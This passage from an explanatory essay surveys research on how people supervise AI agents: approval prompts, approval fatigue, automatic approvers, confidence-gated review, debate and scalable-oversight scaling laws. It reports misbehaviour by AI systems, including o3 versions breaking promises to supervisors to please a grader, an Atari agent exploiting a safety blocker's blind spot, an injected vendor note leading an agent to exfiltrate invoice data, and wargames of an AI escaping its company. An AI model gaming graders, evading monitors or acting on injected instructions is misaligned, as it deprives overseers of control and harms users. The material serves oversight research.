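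Because the agent can't tell harmless new actions from harmful ones, it also avoids harmless things that no mentor has done. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent won't achieve it. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

Like the 2020 agent, this one is an ideal that a real system could only approximate. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines what can go wrong in the approximation. A learned predictor may be accurate on average and still make large errors about actions that are rare in the training data. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to choose the actions whose outcomes the predictor overestimates. The errors can also change when the agent hands control to its mentor. The *Road Runner* agent exploited a similar weakness when it found the corner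 of the screen where the Blocker failed.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

As the number of AI systems grows, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore considers an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. Following this policy earns at most 1 per step but can lose any amount, while doing nothing always earns 0.

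Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first one it meets can have an infinite expected loss. But caution isn't enough when every situation is very unfamiliar, because no agent can then safely find out whether acting would be beneficial.

Their own method acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations. It divides this region into small cells, tries the policy in each, and stops acting in a cell once the results show that acting does harm there. It therefore accepts some bad outcomes, but only where closeness to familiar situations limits how bad they can be. If unfamiliar situations are rare, the total loss over T steps, compared with always making the right choice, grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a loss of 10,000 over a million steps with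 n = 1, and 316,000 with n = 10.

The method also works only if doing nothing is safe. A robot can safely stop folding a towel at any moment, but the robotaxis that waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut added to the congestion around them.

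## How people supervise software agents today

A software agent can usually wait for an answer more safely than a car in traffic can. Such an agent is a language model with tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. Much of the public data on how people supervise these agents comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. In a session, the person types an instruction, and the agent carries out a chain of actions until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Each such round is called a *turn*.

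### Four ways to step in

Of the current ways to supervise agents, approving single actions is the closest to blocking. The agent shows the person a command and waits for a yes or no. In the Atari experiment, the person could see the danger on the screen, but a dangerous command can look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The person could still prevent the harm by saying no, but the request doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

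Interrupting an agent resembles a takeover, but the person seldom does the work. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 32% of interruptions in Claude Code supplied technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People wanted to take the next step themselves in only 7% of interruptions. Most interruptions therefore give the agent a new instruction rather than a demonstration of how to recover.

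Stopping a software agent doesn't return it to a safe state, whereas a driver who takes over a car also steers it back to a safe position. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. Resetting the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the reset.

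Answering the agent's questions is agent-gated. It resembles relabelling in that the person says what to do while the agent keeps control, but the questions are often about the goal, whereas a relabelling expert supplies the right action for a goal that is already known. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 13% of cases it stopped to clarify a vague request.

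Reviewing the finished result also resembles relabelling, though a verdict on a whole run doesn't identify which step was wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people review agents on five tasks each. After a bad result, people typically scanned the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest, which amounts to one label per run. In 5 of the 40 trials they missed an existing error. In two others they downloaded the file and corrected it themselves, which is a full takeover.

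All four also differ from the robotics methods in that a correction normally affects only the rest of the session. A developer may later use it for training, but the next session starts with the same model, so there is no reason to expect the need for help to fall between sessions as it did with the robots.

### What people do in practice

Anthropic also measured how supervision changes with experience, using interactive sessions from people who had signed up since September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let all the agent's actions run without approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The company concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In robotics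 terms, this is a move from blocking to human-gated takeover.

That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the data. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some people may have taken a while to change the setting. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks.

Longer turns could also explain the rise in interruptions, because they give users more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about twelve. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not practice with the tool, but if practice lengthened turns as much, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

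The same analysis found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), as judged by a language model that read the transcripts. The intervention rate used in robotics would be close to zero in most of these sessions and would not measure planning, the person's main contribution.

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop to ask at the right moments.

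Many companies limit in advance how many steps an agent can take before a person intervenes, rather than leaving the timing to the agent or its supervisor. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, including 86 with systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said that their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Developers said in interviews that they limit steps on purpose, because complex problems and unpredictable planning make long runs unreliable. The survey figures therefore measure how much freedom companies allowed their agents, which may be more or less than the agents could handle.

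The survey ran from July to October 2025 and reached people mainly through events and professional networks, so its figures are neither current nor representative. Claude Code takes about ten actions per instruction on average, which looks similar to the survey's result, but it sometimes takes more than 100. In January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

### Approval fatigue

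Approval fatigue means that people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither number is strong evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

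The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

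The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, although the people who had seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. The early rate is the bigger problem, because five testers in six approved the dangerous command before the session could have tired them much. Fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts at work, or didn't care about a test environment that contained nothing of their own. People probably look more carefully when their own files are at stake, but the experiment can't show how much more carefully.

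In the user study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
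| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Even with the barest prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the paid testers' rate. The two groups faced different dangers in different situations. The volunteers had no other work to do, and half of their requests were unsafe. The testers were busy programming and met only one dangerous command, and people tend to miss rare signals. People can probably review an agent's actions moderately well when that is their main task, but badly when it interrupts other work.

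Showing more information clearly reduced unsafe approvals. Whether the consequence statement reduced them further is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range for its effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. The better displays also take about twice as long to read, so someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

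Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from the person. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans have used automatic approval by default. The agent can read files and edit within the project without approval. A language model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the person. The language model does the same job as the Atari Blocker, but it works from written rules instead of a person's recorded decisions.

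The automatic approver blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment with the testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the approver missed 17%, or about nine. In those cases, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says that switching to the automatic approver is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is probably too large for the testers' lack of personal stake to explain all of it.

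### When more requests make oversight worse

If people tire, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. No human reviewers took part. A guard program gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, lets the low scores pass and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer, who catches a dangerous action with probability

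r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions go unreviewed if the guard sends too few requests to the reviewer, but sending too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless requests before the dangerous ones arrive.

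| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan states, this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation shows that the assumption has serious consequences, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. The experiment with paid testers supports the direction of the assumption, but their early refusal rate of 17% is far from the perfect start in the formula. The simulation also leaves out any recovery, though real reviewers can take breaks.

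The shares in the table don't show what to expect in practice. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by the author's labels, because the set is deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Where dangerous actions are rare, a reasonable guard could probably hold back far more requests.

### What to review and when to check

Asking less often helps only if the agent still asks about the right cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' own confidence identifies those cases. Sixteen AI systems each answered 750 questions and stated their confidence in their answers. The questions were about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. A person would review every answer with confidence below a threshold. The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 76% correct answers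 after review, and tested it on the other half.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers that need review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among unreviewed answers | 78% | 84% |
| Correct overall, with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The third row follows from the other figures, assuming reviewers are right 90% of the time. The two systems are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 is better at assigning low confidence to its wrong answers. A person therefore has to review a quarter fewer of its answers.

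One can also compare both with picking answers at random. To allow for chance, Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases. For GPT-5.4, random review of a share x would reach this when

0.728 · (1 − x) + 0.9 · x = 0.81

which gives x = 48%, and the figure for Sonnet 5 is almost the same. GPT-5.4's confidence therefore saves about a fifth of the reviewing, and Sonnet 5's about two-fifths.

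The exact percentages depend on which thresholds each model's confidence values allow. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, so no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better predicted which answers were right. But 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. The percentages also depend on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. If reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 would miss the target at this threshold. Nobody measured how accurate clinicians are at this task after a long run of cases.

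A confidence threshold, like the robots' gates, misses mistakes the agent is confident about. To address this, some companies in the interviews by Pan and colleagues have a second model score each answer, and experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is one of the few ways to estimate how many mistakes the gate misses.

In longer tasks, the timing of a check matters too. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of 20 that spoils everything after it. Someone who checks at the end has to find the mistake and wait for the agent to redo 18 steps. A check after step 5 would have left only three steps to redo, but every check takes time. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best checkpoints from the agent's chance of error at each step and the time that checking, searching and redoing take. Their method starts at the last step and works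 backwards, choosing for each position the next checkpoint that minimises the expected remaining time.

They tested this with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The comparison didn't include evenly spaced checks, so the benefit may come from checking midway at all rather than from the calculation. The agents' errors were also fixed in advance, while a real agent's error rates would have to be estimated.

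### Relabelling by a stronger model

Relabelling every step of an agent's work would take people a very long time, but a stronger model can do it. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in real software. They used DAgger with a 30-billion-parameter teacher model in place of the expert. The teacher also carried out some of the turns itself, and did so less often as training went on.

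On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming problems, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8%. That was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative, in which the student always acts alone and learns from the teacher's probabilities for the words it chose. The gain was smaller on 100 held-out problems from the training collection, where the students solved one and three more problems than with that alternative.

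The saving in human time is large. If an attempt takes 30 turns and a person needs a minute per turn, labelling one attempt at each of the 2,338 training problems would take nearly 1,200 hours. People still have to choose the problems and write the tests that decide whether a bug is fixed. These tests can be a weak point because experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes them, according to research reviewed by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

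DAgger treats the teacher's labels as correct, so somebody also has to find the teacher's mistakes. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that teacher models make mistakes and that many actions can be judged right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its result or the task fails. Its method, SCoRe, therefore looks for the first error in the student's attempt, continues from there and automatically filters out the teacher's own errors. But no teacher model can determine what a particular user wants unless the user says so. The automatic approver in Claude Code failed mostly at judging what the user wanted, and people still largely do that part of supervision themselves.

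## Whether the robot findings carry over to more capable systems

Robots can learn a great deal from little human help. In the UniIntervene++ experiments, a person steered for less than 1% of the training steps, and the finished policies succeeded in about 90% of attempts. An optimist could conclude that a small intervention budget, spent at the right moments, would also be enough for AI systems that write software, run experiments or manage accounts. That conclusion needs six premises:

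- The supervisor recognises a bad action in time.
- The supervisor can supply a better one.
- Somebody can undo the agent's mistakes.
- The agent makes mistakes often enough for people and programs to learn from them.
- The agent acts the same when nobody is watching, and doesn't learn merely to satisfy its overseer.
- Human capacity keeps pace with the number and speed of the agents.

Most of the robot experiments come close to meeting all six, largely because the researchers chose tasks that a person can watch, do and repeat.

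### Seeing that something is wrong

It is easy to see when a robot arm keeps missing its peg, but faulty software often looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent to build six small Python functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed automatic checks, and in two it contained a mistake the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

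Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were single functions with a written list of requirements, so longer and vaguer work is probably harder to check.

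People do better when the danger is obvious. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people to judge material from 3,957 safety-related test items, including plans that an AI agent might carry out. On detailed unsafe plans, the majority view of three unaided people was right 89.7% of the time.

That result is encouraging for supervisors who review plans instead of single actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found four kinds of oversight among 17 developers: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the work afterwards. *Waypoint* (2026) describes live monitoring as rare and notes that some developers treat a plan as a stand-in for the agent's work so that they can review less code. In one deployment, engineers approved 82% of the plans, but that figure doesn't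 show how carefully they read them. An ordinary list of steps also doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the existing code, and reviewers most need to see those steps.

Reviewing results has similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervised a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two.

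The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a moderate gain in accuracy, but its results give no reason to think that a better summary solves the problem. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable.

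### Judging work beyond one's own skill

Robot operators can usually do the task themselves, though many of their corrections are no better than what the robot was about to do. A person supervising a more capable system may have no better action to offer. Luo and colleagues' work on learning from the timing of takeovers suggests that a supervisor who does the task badly can still train a good agent if they judge its actions well. But the supervisor would then have to judge work that they couldn't do, and would probably need an AI's help.

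In *debate*, one form of such help, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technical topics that few people know about. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half had started with a false general belief about the topic.

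Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. So debate helps people change their minds in the right direction, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would score. The percentages correspond to 92 participants, which gives a 95% range of about 47% to 67% for the accuracy after debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

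AI judges are less dependable. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the debaters' replies to each other added little for the extra computing time they took.

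In theory, debate could reduce the human effort enormously. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, a judge has to read. Suppose that a computation consists of s simple logical steps. One AI writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge reads which step that is and checks it, so the judge needs at most

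log₂ s + 3

bits. That is about 23 for a million steps and 33 for a billion.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who checks the disputed step correctly. Since the verdict can depend on that one step, a judge who gets one check in ten wrong can get one verdict in ten wrong. Many real questions also don't divide into steps that anyone can check in isolation, and counting bits doesn't measure how long the judge has to work. Reading which clause of a contract is in dispute takes a second, but deciding what it means could take a lawyer all afternoon.

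Other kinds of AI help can make people worse at correcting the AI, the skill that matters most for oversight. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a reason, were right on only 20.6%. A second method, in which Gemini split the task into parts and answered most of them, had nearly the same effect (36.2% without help and 21.8% with it), even though overall human accuracy rose slightly. The comparison wasn't a proper randomised trial, but the drop is large and appeared with both methods.

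Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of all items. Unassisted people could have corrected it on 12.7% of all items, and assisted people on only about 7%. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of unassisted people would have reached 78.0% accuracy, up from 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried rules based on several estimates of the model's confidence, such as how consistently it gave the same answer, but on average these rules did no better than the more accurate of the two sources alone.

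Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much the same with over 420 participants. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two best answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct answers, and accuracy did not clearly improve where the AI was wrong. Assistance can therefore make a supervisor more accurate but less useful as a check on the AI.

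### When the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger than its overseer. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then rated each side with Elo scores, which come from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

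1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's score − overseer's score) / 400))

so an overseer who is 400 points weaker at a game wins one time in eleven. But a model with 400 points less general ability isn't necessarily 400 points weaker at every game, and the researchers estimated how the two are related for each one.

They used these estimates to predict the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold. Three links that each hold 80% of the time, for example, give a chain that holds 51% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of links, the predicted success rates were:

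| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. No company could rely on these rates, but they don't measure real danger, because the games are short, AI models played the overseers, and in the wargame another AI decided whether the escape had worked. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors functioned, not because they hid them better.

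The differences between the games may be more useful than the percentages. In the main debate test, a more capable debater had almost no extra advantage over the judge, while a more capable judge did clearly better. The choice of oversight method can therefore matter as much as the gap in ability.

### Undoing the damage

In imitation learning theory, corrections greatly reduce the human input an agent needs only if an expert can recover from the agent's wrong moves. An expert can recover from a crumpled towel. Mitchell and colleagues list actions software agents may take that often can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files and making unauthorised payments. A supervisor who notices a leaked customer list even a minute later can't reverse the leak.

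Developers can restore some of the robots' advantage by giving the agent a copy of the system to work on. If the agent deletes or breaks something, they can discard the copy. The browser agent in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran in a contained environment of this kind and needed approval for any action it couldn't reverse. This division is sensible because it saves the person's attention for the few actions where a late correction wouldn't help.

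However, working in a copy protects only what was copied. It can't undo a sent email or show how a real customer would have reacted to one. Someone also has to decide whether to apply the agent's changes to the real system, which is much the same decision the programmers faced when they approved faulty functions with high confidence. The method therefore helps most with mistakes that become visible before the changes go live, and does little about hidden flaws that are discovered months later.

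### Learning from rare mistakes

A more competent agent makes fewer mistakes, so its supervisor has to watch much longer to see each one, as the calculation for *Pong* showed. If the agent instead asks a mentor before acting, no one has to wait for mistakes, but the proven limits on the number of questions are too loose to guarantee that the agent will ask only a few.

Rare mistakes may also leave supervisors less alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a visible failure seems to make people more alert only briefly.

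A language model may not need many examples of real mistakes, because it can work from a written description of what is forbidden. The automatic approver in Claude Code works from such a description, and it blocked most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. This is a good reason not to apply the *Pong* calculation directly to today's systems. However, written rules cover only the dangers people anticipate, and the *Road Runner* agent found an unanticipated one.

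Researchers can also produce mistakes on purpose, as Engels and colleagues did by telling models to insert backdoors into programs. They acknowledge that these backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so a monitor that catches all of them could still miss a real attack.

Planted mistakes might be more valuable for training the supervisors. In the programming study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the increase, as could a growing suspicion that the study contained traps. A company that plants mistakes in ordinary work would also learn how many its supervisors miss, which is otherwise hard to measure.

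### Pleasing the overseer

A robot policy trained to insert pegs presumably has no concept of its supervisor. Language models can reason about who is judging them, and a model may learn to seek the judge's approval instead of the intended goal. As long as the judge rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal, so training cannot favour one over the other.

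Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed only at making the model more capable and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the *grader*, the program that scores its answers, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

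Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it predicted the grader would reward, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. Across 14 programming tests about harmless matters of style, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. After the researchers trained another model to cheat on tests in a separate experiment, its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

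This matters for intervention budgets because any correction can teach the agent either what the task requires or what the supervisor notices. More corrections of the same kind won't distinguish the two, since both lead to the same behaviour wherever the supervisor is looking. Penalising takeovers worked well for robot arms but looks riskier here, because a capable agent might avoid takeovers by hiding its mistakes. That is an inference, and nobody observed it in these experiments.

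The experiment is also limited because it varied what the model believed about the grader, not whether anyone was watching. Models that have been through safety training may behave differently, but Højmark and colleagues argue that such training could also just teach a model what graders reward in the situations it was trained on.

One response is to have another AI monitor the agent all the time. But in a UK AI Security Institute report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A more modest response is to measure the problem, which developers can now do by running the contrastive test at several points in training. They could stop or change the training if the difference grows.

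### Thirty supervisors for a hundred agents

Even a perfect supervisor has limited time. Suppose that an agent takes one action a second for eight hours, which is 28,800 actions, and calls a person on 1% of them. If each call takes 30 seconds, the total is

288 × 30 s = 8,640 s = 2.4 hours

A hundred such agents need 240 hours of human time a day, or 30 people working full time. Each person would answer 960 calls a day without a break. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were approving most of the dangerous commands before their fiftieth prompt, so the last few hundred answers would probably be of little use.

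The calculation assumes that the agents carry on with something else while they wait. If they stop, each works for 100 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, which gives a fan-out of 130/30, or about 4.3. A hundred agents would then keep about 23 people busy, but the agents would do nearly a quarter less work. Neither figure accounts for queues, breaks or the time it takes to understand an unfamiliar problem.

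The number of supervisors needed for a given amount of work depends on the human time per action, which here is 1% of 30 seconds, or 0.3 seconds. Limiting the agents' speed doesn't change this figure. Agents that act ten times more slowly need three supervisors instead of thirty, but they also do a tenth of the work, and a company that makes up for it by running ten times as many agents needs thirty supervisors again. Slowing agents down is still worthwhile where people need time to react.

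Limiting what agents may do is more effective, because they then need a person less often. Agents could work on copies and ask a person only before irreversible actions. If one action in a thousand is irreversible, each agent would then need 14 minutes of human time a day, and three people could serve a hundred agents. An AI reviewer that settles nine requests in ten would save as much time. However, Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of two AI models were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of a model and a group of people (0.41). An AI reviewer will therefore miss some mistakes that a person would have caught, so somebody has to check a sample of its decisions.

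*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. AI tools can narrow the gap by letting each person check more, while faster and more numerous agents widen it. A company with enough qualified people may still decide that using them for oversight costs too much or takes too long. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervisors who rarely do the work themselves lose the skills they need to judge it, and they recommend rotating staff and deliberately preserving those skills.

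### Predictions and analogies

Some of these conclusions rest on experiments with language models and the people who supervise them. They are predictions that further experiments could overturn.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Programmers will go on missing many mistakes that pass the visible checks | Supervisors find nearly all the mistakes that somebody has planted in their ordinary work, without a warning |
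| Seeing an AI's suggested answers makes people less likely to correct its mistakes | In a randomised trial, people who see the suggestions correct more of the AI's mistakes than people who don't |
| Long reinforcement learning without safety training makes models care more about what the grader rewards | The contrastive test shows no rise over the training of several other models |
| In tasks like spotting hidden code, oversight by weaker models fails more often as the gap in ability grows | Newer models play the same games and the overseers' success stays level as the gap widens |

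The staffing figures are arithmetic, so they can be wrong only if their inputs are. A company could check those inputs against records of how often its agents ask for help and how long people take to answer.

Other conclusions are still analogies. The hope that capable agents will need less and less help comes from robots that practised one task against one test of success, whereas software agents get new tasks all the time. The analogy would fail if agents trained on corrections in one kind of work needed just as many corrections in the next. To confirm it, somebody would have to check a random sample of uncorrected work as well as count interventions, because the count also falls when supervisors stop noticing mistakes.

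The expectation that agents which behave well on a copy of a system will behave well on the real one also rests on an analogy with robots. But a language model can sometimes tell practice from real use, which a robot usually can't. If agents did harmful things in live systems that they had never done in equally varied tests, that would refute this expectation.

The pessimistic argument from *Pong*, that competent agents provide too few examples to learn from, is no stronger. A monitor built entirely from written rules and invented examples would refute the argument if it caught nearly all the dangerous actions that investigators later found by other means.
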